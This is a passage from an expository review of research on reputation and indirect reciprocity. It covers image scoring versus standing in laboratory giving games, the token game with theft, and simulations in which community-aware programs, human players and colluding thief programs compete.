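The proof follows from how the counts change. When Ada passes the token to Ben, his count for her goes up by one. If she was his favourite, or tied for favourite, the token comes straight back and the two are locked together. Otherwise, his count for her was below his highest count, and it can rise only a limited number of times before the two are equal. With N players and a highest starting count of M, a pair must therefore form within N(N − 1)M + 1 passes.

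Weijland suggests the game can serve as a basic model of clientelism or corruption. He gives the example of commodity traders who remember which colleagues have helped them and keep dealing with those colleagues even when someone else offers a better price.

Differences between the Giving Game and the JHG limit the comparison. The Giving Game has a single token, so only two players can benefit once a pair has formed. In the JHG, all players have tokens every round, so many pairs and groups can trade at once. The popularity of two players who give only to each other grows by 6% a round, just as it would if everyone gave to everyone, so loyal pairs need not reduce total popularity. A player left without a partner loses 1% a round by keeping every token, but can gain 12% in a round by robbing a paired player of equal popularity who keeps no tokens for defence.

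In Skaggs and Crandall's simulations, cooperative agents also gave spare tokens to others at random, which could start new exchanges. The Giving Game has no spare tokens, because the holder must always give the token to the most loyal giver. Weijland proposes, but does not analyse, versions with several tokens, with tokens that expire, and with players who can keep tokens. He also leaves open whether repaying the most loyal giver is a Nash equilibrium.

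### How far the results depend on the set-up

Some results for the JHG do not depend on the exact multipliers. Between two equally popular players, mutual keeping is the one-round equilibrium as long as kept tokens have any value. Mutual giving is better for both players whenever giving has a higher multiplier than keeping.

Results about theft are more sensitive. The table shows what happens if the multiplier for taking changes while those for keeping and giving stay at 0.95 and 1.3.

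| Multiplier for taking | Share a player must keep so that robbing them is worth no more than a repaid gift | How many times more popular a thief must be to gain by attacking a full defence |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 0% | 3.7 |
| 1.6 | 19% | 2.5 |
| 2.0 | 35% | 1.9 |

The update rate affects how quickly a thief can become dominant. With a rate of 0.2, Ben's first theft leaves him nearly three times as popular as Ada, so she can no longer deter him even by keeping everything. With a rate of 0.1, his popularity would be 119 and hers 74, and she could still protect herself by keeping everything.

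The evolutionary results also depend on which strategies the researchers included, because replicator dynamics can change how common a strategy is but cannot add a new one. Parasites persisted in societies that started with them but could not arise in societies that started without them. Likewise, a strategy that could drive parasites out would have no effect unless the researchers had included it.

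Such strategies may exist but be hard for evolution to preserve. Skaggs and colleagues set programs by hand to retaliate on behalf of their friends, and these programs defeated two colluding thieves. The programs lost this ability after evolving further with each one rewarded for its own success. Kretchmer and Crandall (2026) have since tested three mechanisms meant to help self-interested agents evolve a defence against hostile coalitions.

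## Laboratory experiments on giving and punishing by reputation

People in laboratory games choose their own strategies, unlike simulated players, whose strategies researchers set. They play for real money, and the experimenters control what they know about each other. Experimenters can therefore test whether people favour those who have given, whether they care why someone refused, and whether they still give when nobody who could reward them will know.

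### Giving to those who have given

In *Cooperation through image scoring in humans*, Wedekind and Milinski (2000) turned Nowak and Sigmund's model into a game for Swiss students. They formed seven groups of ten and one of nine. In each of six rounds, every student had a chance to give 2 francs to a randomly chosen player, who would receive 4. The students played under pseudonyms and knew that the people they helped could not pay them back. Before each decision, the donor could see every earlier choice the recipient had made.

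In seven of the eight groups, players who received money had higher image scores on average than players whom donors refused. If scores had made no difference, at least seven groups would have shown this difference only about 3.5% of the time.

Wedekind and Milinski did not report the average scores, so a replication gives a better idea of the size of the effect. Russell and colleagues (2020), in *Cooperation through Image Scoring*, ran the game with 60 people in London, again in groups of ten. A gift cost the donor 50 pence and gave the recipient £2. Donors saw how often the recipient had given in the recipient's last five turns. After adjustment for differences between groups and rounds, recipients whom donors helped scored 0.92 points above average, and those whom donors refused scored 0.46 below. The gap is about 1.4 points, on a scale where the best and worst possible scores are ten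 points apart.

Donors therefore used the scores, but only loosely, since they gave often to low scorers and refused many high scorers. When Russell and colleagues analysed the same decisions in a second way, the effect appeared only with the adjusted scores, and only when they excluded players who always or never gave. They also failed to reproduce another of Wedekind and Milinski's findings, that people who seldom gave reserved their gifts for players with very high scores.

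Russell and colleagues count nine earlier experiments that used the same basic game. Donors favoured generous recipients in all nine, which gives the main result more support than a single small replication could. Five of the nine shared an author with the original study.

### Carrying a reputation into a public goods game

In *Reputation helps solve the ‘tragedy of the commons’*, Milinski, Semmann and Krambeck (2002) tested whether needing a good reputation in a giving game would also make people pay into a common pot. Panchanathan and Boyd's theory of linked games came two years later.

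The players were 114 first-year students in Hamburg, in 19 groups of six. In the giving game, a donor could pay 2.50 German marks to give the recipient 4. In the public goods game, each player could pay 2.50 marks into a pot, which the experimenters doubled and divided equally among all six. Players kept the same pseudonym in both games, and a screen showed how each recipient had behaved in both.

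Ten groups alternated between the public goods game and the giving game for 16 rounds. The other nine played eight rounds of the public goods game, then eight of the giving game. In these nine groups, contributions to the pot declined over the first eight rounds, as they usually do. In the alternating groups, contributions did not decline significantly, and the players earned more from the pot.

Players who had kept their money in a public goods round were more likely to be refused a gift in the next giving round. A contributor got back only 0.83 of the 2.50 marks contributed and so lost 1.67, while receiving a gift was worth 4 marks. Contributing was therefore profitable if, on average, it brought a total of more than 0.42 extra gifts over all later giving rounds.

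After round 16, every group played four more public goods rounds. The experimenters told ten of the groups that there would be no more giving, and contributions in these groups fell. Contributions stayed up in the other nine, where players had to allow for the possibility of more giving rounds. Since the announcement was the only planned difference, the players must have been contributing partly because they expected their reputation to matter later.

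The refusals could also have been direct reciprocity. The same six people played both games, so a donor who turned away a free rider may have been taking revenge for their own loss. Milinski describes a 2005 test of this by Semmann and colleagues. Twelve students played the giving game in two groups of six and the public goods game in different groups, each made up of three players from each giving group. A donor could therefore meet a free rider who had cost them money or one who had exploited other people. Donors treated the two alike, which supports reputation over revenge as the explanation.

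People also reward generosity that benefits nobody in the group. In another of the experiments that Milinski reviews, players could give to the children's charity UNICEF after each decision about helping a fellow player. Each of the 12 groups contained one student who secretly followed instructions. All 12 of these students helped fellow players every other time, but six always gave to UNICEF and six never did. Donors refused to help the students who gave to UNICEF 30% of the time, and those who didn't 52% of the time.

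Players lost money by donating to UNICEF, because each mark they gave brought back only a third of a mark in extra help. Donating may have benefited them in another way. In an unannounced ballot at the end, players chose a delegate for the students' council, and the six charitable students received eight votes, while the other six received three. In control groups where nobody could see the donations, players gave far less to UNICEF.

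### Rewarding givers or earning a good name

People who give only when others are watching may have no wish to reward anyone. In *Strategic investment in reputation*, Semmann, Krambeck and Milinski (2004) tested how far people adjust to being watched by giving each player two pseudonyms. Players used one in both the public goods game and the giving game, and the other only in the public goods game, where their actions under it had no effect on later gifts. Twenty groups of six played some rounds under each name, with the order reversed for half the groups. Players contributed much more to the public good under the name they also used in the giving game.

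It is harder to tell whether people also reward givers for its own sake. Ada may help Cora, who has a good record, to reward her or to improve Ada's own record, and in most experiments a single gift does both. Engelmann and Fischbacher (2009), in *Indirect reciprocity and strategic reputation building in an experimental helping game*, separated the two motives by hiding half of the records.

The experiment had five sessions in Zurich with 16 students each. A session had 80 rounds, and in each round the program paired the players at random. A donor who gave lost 6 points, and the recipient gained 15. Ten points were worth one franc. A player's record was their last five decisions as a donor. Donors could see it either in the first 40 rounds or in the last 40, and everyone knew about the switch in advance. While a record was hidden, its owner could not gain by giving.

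The table shows how often donors gave, once recipients had a full record of five decisions.

| | Recipient's record visible | Recipient's record hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Donor's record visible | 74% | 69% |
| Donor's record hidden | 37% | 32% |

Donors gave about twice as often when others would see their decision, and a short calculation suggests that giving in public could be profitable. Each decision stayed on a player's record for five more turns as donor, and in that time the player would be a recipient about five times. Help was worth 15 points to the recipient, so a donor would recover the 6 points given up if the gift raised the chance of receiving help by 8 percentage points each time (5 × 0.08 × 15 = 6).

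But donors with hidden records still gave about a third of the time, even to recipients they knew nothing about. Engelmann and Fischbacher suggest that some players help unconditionally or care about the group's total earnings. In all five sessions, donors with hidden records also gave more often to recipients with better records. This is evidence of a taste for rewarding givers, since these donors had no reputation to gain. Engelmann and Fischbacher accept that the donors may have wanted to look good to the experimenter, or may have carried over a habit from the rounds in which their record was visible, but point out that they rewarded givers in either case.

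Donors with visible records paid less attention to whom they helped, because a gift to anyone improved their own score. About 15% of players gave strategically without regard to the recipient's record, and they earned more than discriminators, the players who rewarded givers. Leimar and Hammerstein had predicted that such strategic players could displace discriminators. The experiment could not test this because players could not reproduce or copy the top earners, but it did show that real players are tempted to give this way when the stakes are real.

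### Do people care why someone refused?

Unlike standing, image scoring penalizes justified refusals to give. In most games the two rules lead to nearly the same choices, so experimenters have to create situations in which the choices differ.

Milinski, Semmann and colleagues (2001), in *Cooperation through indirect reciprocity*, tested whether people judge others by image score or by standing. They formed 23 groups, each with six students and one planted player who never gave, and each group played 16 rounds. Image scorers and players who go by standing should both refuse to give to the planted player, but only image scorers should then be less willing to give to the students who refused.

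Donors refused students who had refused the planted player almost as often as image scoring would predict, and much more often than standing would. The students seemed to expect this, since they made up for refusing the planted player by refusing others less. They would have had no reason to do this if they had expected donors to excuse their refusals.

In 12 of the groups, players were also told whom each recipient had refused, which made no obvious difference. This is weaker evidence against standing than it seems, because players in all the groups had watched every encounter and could have remembered it. Milinski argues that people prefer image scoring because standing fails too easily when records are incomplete. Incomplete records cannot explain the result in this experiment, so his argument must be that people bring the habit of image scoring from outside the laboratory.

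Reviewers disagree about an experiment that Bolton, Katok and Ockenfels published in 2005. Milinski cites it as agreeing with his result, while Russell and colleagues cite it as evidence for standing. Gaudeul and colleagues recalculated its figures to compare them with their own experiment, so readers can see where the disagreement comes from.

Their own experiment had 168 participants in Göttingen, in 14 groups of 12. No two people met more than once in the 11 rounds. Giving cost the donor either €0.50 or €1 and brought the recipient €2.50, and the experimenters paid out one round chosen at random. From the third round on, donors knew what the recipient had done last time, and whether the person the recipient faced then was a giver or a refuser. The table shows how often donors gave in the two experiments, with columns for different ratios of the cost of giving to its benefit.

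| Recipient's last decision | Bolton, 20% | Gaudeul, 20% | Gaudeul, 40% | Bolton, 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave to a giver | 91% | 86% | 82% | 66% |
| Gave to a refuser | 77% | 85% | 69% | 50% |
| Refused a giver | 50% | 47% | 47% | 26% |
| Refused a refuser | 71% | 49% | 40% | 31% |

The last two rows would be the same if everyone went by image. If everyone went by standing, donors would help those who had refused a refuser as readily as those who had given. The first column seems to partly support standing, but its last two figures come from only ten and seven decisions. In the other three columns, the last two rows are close. On average, then, people treated a justified refusal much like an unjustified one.

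The rates also show how much a person lost in future help by refusing to give. Suppose Ada is playing the version of Gaudeul and colleagues' game in which giving cost €0.50, and she meets someone who refused last time. If she gives anyway, her chance of receiving help in her next encounter is 85% instead of 49%, a difference worth €0.90. If she meets a giver, helping is worth about €0.98. Both amounts exceed the €0.50 cost, so she gains almost as much by helping a refuser as by helping a giver, which is the flaw that theorists found in image scoring. When giving cost €1, helping was worth only €0.73 and €0.88 respectively, so she would have earned more by keeping her money. Participants in that version still gave 68% of the time.

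Averages can hide differences between people. In rounds 5 and 11, Gaudeul and colleagues asked participants to say in advance what they would do for each of the four histories in the table. The round 11 answers show each person's strategy.

| Strategy | Giving costs 20% of the benefit | Giving costs 40% of the benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Gives to everyone | 27% | 30% |
| Refuses anyone who refused | 25% | 30% |
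| Refuses only those who refused a giver | 13% | 6% |
| Refuses only those who refused a refuser | 15% | 7% |
| Never gives | 7% | 14% |
| Any other strategy | 12% | 13% |

Some people excuse justified refusals, but at least as many do the opposite and punish only the justified ones, so the two groups cancel out in the averages. Those who excused justified refusals tended to score higher on a short test of how carefully people reflect before answering, which fits the view that judging others by standing takes more thought.

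Gaudeul and colleagues' model predicts the first four strategies in the table. About three quarters of participants used one of them, and more than nine in ten of those who used one in round 5 also used one in round 11. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that slips could explain the rest, apart from the people who never gave. The fit is weaker evidence for standing than for simpler rules, though, because more than half of all participants either gave to everyone or refused anyone who had refused, and neither strategy requires knowing whom the recipient had faced. The model also predicted that more people would punish only justified refusals when giving became more expensive, but fewer did.

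Swakman and colleagues published further evidence on the use of such information in 2016, and Gaudeul and colleagues cite it in support of their model. In a later experiment by Okada and colleagues, summarized by Russell and colleagues, people used some of the available details about a recipient's past and ignored others. Overall, the evidence fits a mixed population better than one with the single shared norm that most theory on the leading eight assumes.

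### Scores in a game where nobody can be singled out

In the Hamburg experiment, players had a second game in which they could refuse to give to a free rider without hurting anyone else. Duca and Nax (2018), in *Groups and scores*, removed the second game but kept the scores.

The experiment had 192 participants in Zurich, in sessions of 16. In each of 60 rounds, the program reshuffled the participants into groups of four, and each person decided whether to contribute to a common pot. Nobody had a score in the first 20 rounds. In the remaining 40, most sessions used two of the following four rules for 20 rounds each, and two control sessions continued without scores.

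- **Image scoring:** players saw whether each member of their new group had contributed in the previous round.
- **Group scoring:** each player's score was the share of their previous group that had contributed.
- **Self-scoring:** players rated their group with up to three stars, and a player's score depended on the stars that the other members had awarded.
- **Automatic self-scoring:** the program awarded the stars as a truthful player would have done.

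Self-scoring and its automatic version raised contributions in the first round, and image scoring may have too. Contributions then declined steadily under every rule, about as fast as without scores.

Participants contributed more often when their group had more high scorers, but not often enough to keep cooperation going. If three quarters of a group had contributed last time, its members would have had to contribute at least three quarters of the time to keep the number of good scores steady. On average, participants contributed less than 80% as often as they needed to. Each round therefore produced fewer good scores, which led participants to contribute less in the next round.

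Duca and Nax think the most likely reason is that players could not punish defectors or reward contributors individually. Under group scoring, a good player who withheld a contribution because of one free rider lowered the scores of the other two members.

This is strong evidence against the idea that making records public is enough to save a public good, but weaker evidence against reputation in groups generally. Each score reflected only the last round, so nobody could build up a reputation, and participants first saw the scores after watching cooperation decline for 20 rounds. The image rule also gave a bad score to anyone who held back, even if they did so because of a free rider. The experiment did not test the norms that Wei and colleagues found to be stable, which would have left that player's reputation intact.

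### Fines, rewards and gossip

Milinski reports in his review that contributions to a public good stay high if players can fine each other, but the fines usually use up what the group gains. In an experiment that Gürerk and colleagues published in 2006, participants repeatedly chose between a group with fines and a group without. Most avoided the group with fines at first, perhaps because they suspected the fines would use up the gains, but more and more of them moved to it.

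When participants had a single vote at the start, most chose a game in which they could reward each other over one in which they could fine each other. But in direct comparisons, rewards did not produce more cooperation than fines, and among experienced players they produced less.

Rockenbach and Milinski (2006) compared groups that could only fine each other with groups that also played a giving game in which reputation mattered, over 20 rounds. Players with both options imposed far fewer fines, but they concentrated those fines on free riders, whom they punished more severely than players with only fines did. Groups with both options also cooperated more efficiently, and participants who could choose preferred the combination to reputation alone.

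The result is hard to reconcile with Ohtsuki and colleagues' finding that refusing help works better than fining when information is good, but their model had no public goods game. It fits better with Murase's model, in which players seldom have to use the fines that deter free riding.

Milinski reports that people gain a reputation by rewarding others, not by punishing them, and that even fining a free rider leaves the punisher's reputation unchanged. Some theoretical norms, by contrast, require onlookers to think well of punishers. Rockenbach and Milinski (2011) studied how people present themselves to possible partners and found that participants hid their severe punishment of others.

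In most of these experiments, a screen also showed players what others had done. Outside the laboratory, much of this information comes from gossip. In 2008, Sommerfeld, Krambeck and Milinski tested whether gossip would work as well, using a trust game in which one player can send money to another. The experimenter triples the amount sent, and the receiver decides how much to send back. Senders relied heavily on what others had said about the receiver's behavior in an earlier giving game. Milinski concludes that gossip can spread reputations fairly reliably, especially when people hear several statements about the same person.

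### What short games among strangers leave open

A session of an hour or two can show that people favour givers, but not that they would keep doing so. In the London replication, people who made more gifts tended to earn less, with a correlation of −0.52. Russell and colleagues think that 12 rounds were too few for generosity to earn a return.

Some of that correlation was probably due to chance. The program assigned roles at random, so a player with more turns as donor had fewer as recipient and earned less for that reason alone. Final image scores, which depend less on the number of turns, had no significant relation to earnings. But this doesn't show that generosity increases earnings either. Testing that would require games long enough for people to notice who does well and change their own strategy.

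The games also leave out the disagreements about reputation that disrupt cooperation in theoretical models. Participants usually saw an error-free record kept by a computer or an experimenter, and everyone who looked up the same player saw the same record. High rates of giving in the laboratory are therefore weak evidence about groups in which each person has to remember, or guess, what the others have done.

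Experimenters choose strangers to keep friendship and direct repayment out of the results, while in a village or workplace the same two people may meet again the next day, and someone who dislikes a partner can often find another. Most participants were also students, and many could guess that the experimenter was interested in how generous they were. Russell and colleagues tried to avoid prompting players by never telling them what the scores were for, but some players may then have ignored the scores because they saw no use for them.

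The giving games also gave wealthy participants none of the power that popular players have in the JHG, so others had little reason to seek their favour.

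## People and programs playing the token game with theft

The evidence on how people play the JHG comes from one group of researchers at Brigham Young University, who recorded games among experienced players and wrote programs to play alongside them.

### A war between two groups

Skaggs and colleagues describe a game in which seven people began by giving each other tokens, apparently at random. By round 9 they had split into two groups, one with Players 2, 3, 4 and 6 and the other with Players 0, 1 and 5. Trade within each group had made everyone more popular, but members of the larger group were more popular than those of the smaller one.

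In round 13, Player 1 attacked Player 6 and briefly gained from it. In the next round, Players 2 and 3 joined Player 6 in striking back. The smaller group was less united, and Players 0 and 1 did not help when Player 5 began attacking the larger group. By round 17, the smaller group had no power left. Player 0 lost its power too, despite staying out of both attacks, so group membership seems to have mattered more than individual conduct.

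Player 3 then began keeping most of their tokens while the other three winners went on trading. Player 2 attacked Player 3, and later Player 4 did too. They may have been punishing Player 3 for no longer giving anything back, or robbing a player who had no friends left.

All seven could have become popular by giving equally to each other throughout the game. Skaggs and colleagues found that every game they watched took a different course, so wars like this one may not be common.

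### How CAB plays

Skaggs and colleagues wrote a program called CAB (Community-Aware Behavior) that handles alliances of this kind. In each round it takes three steps.

It first sorts the players into communities, using the running record of who has helped and harmed whom. A standard procedure called the Louvain method chooses the groups so that most help occurs within them and most harm between them.

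CAB then decides which community it would like to belong to. It considers moving to another group, adding or dropping one member, and merging its group with another. It scores each option on five points:

- how well the group matches the existing pattern of help and harm
- how close the group's combined popularity is to a target
- how popular CAB itself would be compared with the other members
- how much the members have given to CAB
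- how much the members repay each other

The second and third points depend on popularity, and the last two correspond to direct reciprocity and reputation. CAB adds up the five scores, weighted by its settings, and picks the group with the highest total.

Finally, CAB divides its tokens. It sets some aside for defence, then decides whether to attack. It can attack to avenge itself or a friend, or without provocation to strengthen its own group. It gives what is left to the members of its chosen group, with more for those who have repaid it, and keeps any tokens it finds no recipient for.

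Thirty settings control all this, and different values produce very different players. Kretchmer and Crandall list the values that the researchers once chose by hand. With these, CAB keeps 20% of its tokens in the first round, close to the 19% that makes robbing an equal no better than trading with them. It gives high priority to avenging itself and its friends, and never attacks unprovoked. It also applies the idea of standing to attacks, by not avenging a friend against a player who only hit back and did not overreact.

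Skaggs and colleagues also used simulated evolution to choose the settings. They started with random values, let the programs play 200 games per generation, and bred new programs from the more successful ones for 200 generations. Each program had 90 values, divided into three sets for when it was poor, middling or rich.

### Twenty-four people among programs

The evolved programs then played with 24 people in 18 games of eight players. Each game included two, four, or six programs, with six games of each kind. Each person played one game of each kind. Games lasted 21 to 25 rounds, and people earned money in proportion to their final popularity. They knew that about half of their opponents would be programs, but not which ones.

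People finished slightly more popular than the programs on average, but a difference that large would arise by chance about 13% of the time. The two groups used their tokens differently, as the table shows. "Poor" means having less than 75% of the average popularity at the time, and "rich" means more than 125%.

| | People gave | People kept | People took | CAB gave | CAB kept | CAB took |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
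| All | 76% | 16% | 8% | 63% | 37% | 0.1% |
| Poor | 64% | 24% | 12% | 36% | 63% | 0.4% |
| Middle | 79% | 14% | 7% | 69% | 31% | Under 0.1% |
| Rich | 81% | 12% | 7% | 66% | 34% | 0% |

Poor people gave less, kept more and stole more than rich people. Popularity was therefore a rough sign of generosity in these games. The table does not show whether the wealth or the generosity came first. People may have become rich because they gave and received gifts in return, or they may have given more because their wealth allowed it and they had less to fear.

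Rich people devoted a smaller share of their tokens to theft, but their thefts could do more damage. A player at 300 who uses 7% of their tokens for theft attacks with a weight of 21, while a player at 50 who uses 12% attacks with a weight of 6.

People ended up very popular or very unpopular more often than programs, most of which finished in between. Games with more programs tended to have higher average popularity and less inequality. Skaggs and colleagues measured inequality with the Gini index, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and close to 1 if one player has nearly everything.

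The game's equations help explain this, since kept tokens add a little to total popularity and stolen ones add nothing. Total popularity would grow by about 2.7% a round if everyone used tokens as the average person did, and by about 3.4% if everyone played like the average program, even though the programs gave less. Both figures would be slightly higher if they accounted for the greater weight of popular players' tokens.

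The programs were poor at dealing with aggressors. In one game with four people and four programs, a person attacked another person in round 7. The victim hit back with the help of a human friend, but a program that was also the victim's friend did nothing. In the same game, two programs formed a lasting partnership with a person who grew strong by occasionally robbing others. They gave this partner less after each attack but never treated the partner as a danger to themselves.

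### Two thieves against eight programs

To test this weakness, Skaggs and colleagues put eight CABs in a society with two programs written to steal together. In the first round, each thief keeps all its tokens, which protects it and lets the other thief recognize it. From then on, both thieves attack the weakest other player, trying to reduce that player's popularity to zero.

If two thieves attack a player who keeps 20% of her tokens, and all three have a popularity of 100, a weight of 180 gets through. She loses 57.6 points and each thief gains 28.8, which is more than the 26 each could get from a repaid gift. The table gives average popularity after 30 rounds for CABs with different settings.

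| How the CABs got their settings | CABs | Thieves |
|---|---|---|
| Evolved without thieves | 15.7 | 146.6 |
| Evolved with thieves | 71.5 | 65.3 |
| Written by hand to avenge friends | 262.4 | 13.2 |
| Written by hand, then evolved without thieves | 9.4 | 144.9 |
| Written by hand, then evolved with thieves | 19.6 | 125.1 |

The CABs in the first row were trained the same way as those that had done nearly as well as people in the mixed games. They traded successfully with each other but could not defend each other.

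The CABs that evolved with thieves learned only to keep their tokens, which stopped them from being robbed but meant giving up almost all trade. Two thieves who attack an equally popular player who keeps everything would each end the round at 96, compared with 99 if they kept their own tokens, so they no longer gain by stealing. But players who keep everything lose 1% a round and have about 74 points after 30 rounds, close to the 71.5 in the table.

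Kretchmer and Crandall report nearly the same score for CABs trained this way, 71.8, but the thieves score 0.4 instead of 65.3. This may be because the two papers describe the thieves slightly differently. In the 2024 version, a thief keeps the tokens it does not need for its attack, while in the later version it attacks with all of them. A thief that keeps tokens loses little, but one that attacks with everything and always fails loses 20% a round and soon has almost nothing.

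The hand-written CABs did far better because they attacked anyone who robbed their friends. At the start, two thieves need all their tokens for an attack and have none left for defence. After one successful theft, each has about 109 points. If four players with 100 points each attack the same thief in the next round, they can reduce it to zero, even if it robs someone else at the same time. In a typical game, several CABs lost much of their popularity early, but all of them survived and grew by trading once the thieves were powerless.

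### Why selection removes the defence

This defence disappeared with further evolution, whether or not the training games included thieves. Without thieves, programs that stopped avenging friends did no worse. The loss is harder to explain when thieves were present, because the defence helped everyone else so much.

Skaggs and colleagues attribute this to selection on each program's own success, which pushed the programs away from attacking. For example, suppose a thief at 130 keeps half its tokens for defence, and some players at 100 attack it with all of theirs.

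| Number of avengers | Gain for each avenger |
|---|---|
| 1 | 11 |
| 2 | 22 |
| 3 | 25 |
| 4 | 27 |

A player who trades instead gains 26 from a repaid gift, so avenging a friend earns more than trading does only if at least three others join in during the same round. A program that meets random opponents from the pool isn't guaranteed that many allies. If mutation makes avengers rarer, those that remain earn less from each attack, and selection removes them too. A new avenger then has nobody to join, so the defence doesn't come back.

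Even where avengers are common, a program may do well by letting others fight the thieves. The thieves always choose the weakest player, so a program only has to avoid being the weakest. Skaggs and colleagues also judged success partly by how a program ranked against the others in its games, and saving rivals does not improve a program's rank. They did not test how much each effect contributed.

To test a remedy, Kretchmer and Crandall trained some programs only with copies of themselves and others with half copies and half random members of the pool, instead of training each program with random members only. Two thieves took part in every training game. The table gives the programs' average popularity after 30 rounds, including that of a version that could send messages.

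| Training partners | Two thieves, no messages | Two thieves, messages | No thieves, no messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the pool | 81 | 85 | 123 |
| Half copies, half random | 136 | 153 | 240 |
| Copies only | 149 | 181 | 283 |

Training each program with copies of itself brought back joint defence without changing what the programs were rewarded for. When every program in a game has the same settings, a change that makes one avenge its friends makes them all do it. There are always enough avengers, and the benefit of saving a friend goes to another program with the same settings.

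The thieves lost nearly everything against all these programs in more than 93% of cases, but the programs differed in how much they still gave away. Against thieves and without messages, those trained with random partners kept 81% of their tokens and gave away 18%. Those trained with copies kept 44%, used about 4% to attack, and gave away 52%, compared with 86% when there were no thieves.

The messages let programs propose groups, announce attacks and accuse others of theft. An accusation lowers a program's trust in the accused, especially if the program trusts the accuser, so reputations can spread through gossip. Messages helped against thieves but not when the programs played only among themselves. Kretchmer and Crandall also added a mechanism for identifying threats, which responded to groups that were aggressive, large or growing quickly. It made no significant difference on its own.

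### Modelling how people play

The evolved CABs rarely stole and kept more than twice as much as people did, so they are a poor guide to human behaviour. Skaggs and Crandall therefore fitted programs to records of people playing. Of their 66 games, 47 had only human players. They set aside 15 of these all-human games for testing and fitted the programs to the remaining 51 games, which contained 335 records of individual people.

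They compared CAB with tit-for-tat, which does to others what they last did to it. Seven settings determined how tit-for-tat began and what it did when it had received more or less than it could repay. For both programs, they tried fitting a single set of values to the average player and a collection of 100 sets to represent the variety among players. A search procedure built this collection by looking for sets that between them closely matched every recorded player.

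Skaggs and Crandall then had programs of each kind play among themselves, with four simulations for each test game. They compared the results with those of the human groups on 11 measures, including average popularity, inequality, use of tokens, and how much players split into groups. The table combines the 11 measures into one distance from the human groups, where a lower number means a closer match.

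| Model | Distance |
|---|---|
| CAB, 100 sets of values | 3.4 |
| CAB, evolved for its own success | 7.1 |
| Tit-for-tat, 100 sets of values | 7.7 |
| CAB, fitted to the average player | 9.2 |
| Tit-for-tat, fitted to the average player | 11.6 |
| Random moves in human proportions | 18.8 |

Only the first model was statistically indistinguishable from people (p = 0.486). This does not prove that it plays as people do, and with only 15 test games, the comparison may have missed differences. But CAB beat tit-for-tat under both fitting methods, which suggests that people act as members of groups as well as repaying how others have treated them. Tit-for-tat produced societies with too little division into groups.

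Varying the parameter values mattered at least as much as the choice of program. Tit-for-tat with 100 sets of values resembled people more closely than CAB with one set. Programs fitted to the average player gave away most of their tokens and hardly ever stole, so their societies were richer and more equal than human ones. Fitting to the average misses the few people who steal a lot and can change the outcome for everyone. This agrees with the laboratory evidence that different people in a group usually follow different rules.

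None of the models changed their behaviour from round to round the way people did. CAB was too consistent, even when Skaggs and Crandall fitted it to human play, while tit-for-tat kept swinging back and forth.

### Can people spot the programs?

A program could match human groups on these measures and still behave oddly as an individual. To check for this, Skaggs and Crandall recruited eight experienced players for eight games, each with four people and four human-trained CABs. The players knew there were four of each, and after each game they said which of the others they thought were people.

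The players correctly guessed whether another player was a person or a program 56.7% of the time. Skaggs and Crandall compare this with a chance rate of 57.1% and conclude that the players could not tell the difference. But a player would score 57.1% by calling all seven others programs, since four of them were. Randomly labelling four as programs and three as people would be right only 51% of the time on average. The players may therefore have had a slight ability to spot the programs, but with 224 guesses by only eight people, the difference could easily be luck.

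In one of these games, two people attacked each other in round 9. In the next round, three of the four programs and both of the remaining people sided with the better connected of the two and attacked the other, who never fully recovered. A victim with few friends might therefore get no help from onlookers, even if the attack was unjustified.

The eight people in this study used 15% of their tokens to steal, nearly twice the share in the study with 24 people, and gave away 60%, compared with 76% in the larger study. Human play can therefore differ a good deal between small groups. The recorded games had at most 12 players, and most of the people already knew the game well. Beginners might be easier to rob, and players in a larger society might have more trouble tracking who has attacked whom. Skaggs and Crandall also note that people from other cultures might follow norms that CAB cannot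 represent.

### What human-trained programs do with power

Human-trained CABs did not reliably defend each other. When Kretchmer and Crandall put eight of them with the two thieves, the CABs ended at 57 on average and the thieves at 48. The CABs reduced the thieves to almost nothing in about half the games, but in many others the thieves defeated them one by one.

Human-trained CABs did better against programs that seldom stole. In games with five human-trained CABs and five programs trained with copies of themselves, the human-trained ones averaged 321 and the others 200. In many of these games, everyone grew steadily together. In others, several human-trained CABs became very popular, then robbed the other programs, and even some other human-trained CABs, until the victims had nothing left. Kretchmer and Crandall never saw a program trained with copies of itself do this after becoming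 strong.

The gap nearly disappeared when the programs trained with copies could send messages. They averaged 230, and the human-trained CABs averaged 244. Without messages, the programs trained with copies often failed to stop partners who cooperated until they were strong enough to steal, and by then it was usually too late. The mechanism for identifying threats was supposed to catch such players early, but the only thieves in training had attacked from the second round, so the programs had never had to learn to watch for a cooperative partner who was growing too strong.

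## Whether people give to those who already have more

Rich people in the JHG gave away a larger share of their tokens than poor people did, but it was unclear whether the wealth or the generosity came first. Experimenters can avoid this problem by handing out wealth at random and then comparing how people treat rich and poor givers.

### The size of a gift and the share it takes

Suppose Ada has 100 points and gives away 10, while Cora has 10 points and gives away 5. Ada gave twice as much, but Cora gave half of what she had and Ada only a tenth. Other players then return 30 points to the two, divided in proportion to a score. The table compares four possible scores.

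| What the score measures | Ada's score | Cora's score | Ada ends with | Cora ends with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of gifts (image scoring) | 1 | 1 | 105 | 20 |
| Size of the gift | 10 | 5 | 110 | 15 |
| Share of the giver's points | 10% | 50% | 95 | 30 |
| Points left after giving (popularity) | 90 | 5 | 118.4 | 6.6 |

Ada started 90 points ahead. Her lead shrinks to 65 if others reward the share of their points that players give, and to 85 under image scoring, which would have given her the same credit for a gift of 1. Her lead grows to 95 if others reward the size of the gift, and to almost 112 if they follow popularity, in which case Cora gets back less than a third of what she gave.

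Rewarding larger gifts is reasonable, since a recipient is better off with 10 points than with 5. In the JHG, a rich partner who gives a small share can be worth more than a poor partner who gives a large one. But rich players can more easily give large gifts, so a player who rewards gift size is partly rewarding wealth.

Hackel and Zaki (2018) tested whether people give to those who already have more in *Propagation of Economic Inequality Through Reciprocity and Reputation*. The Association for Psychological Science describes their two experiments in *How Reciprocity Can Magnify Inequality*. The researchers randomly gave some online participants 200 points and others 60. These "givers" repeatedly chose whether to share 20% or 50% of their points with a future participant. A rich giver who shared 20% gave 40 points, more than the 30 a poor giver gave by sharing 50%.

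A second group, the recipients, chose which givers to interact with over a series of rounds. After each choice, they saw how many points the giver had available and how many the giver had shared. In a surprise task at the end, recipients could share points with each giver. They had a separate, equal sum for each one, so they had nothing to gain by favouring richer givers.

Recipients returned a larger share to givers who usually gave half. They also returned more to rich givers than to poor givers who had given the same share, so the size of the gift mattered too. This widened the wealth gap that the experimenters had created at random.

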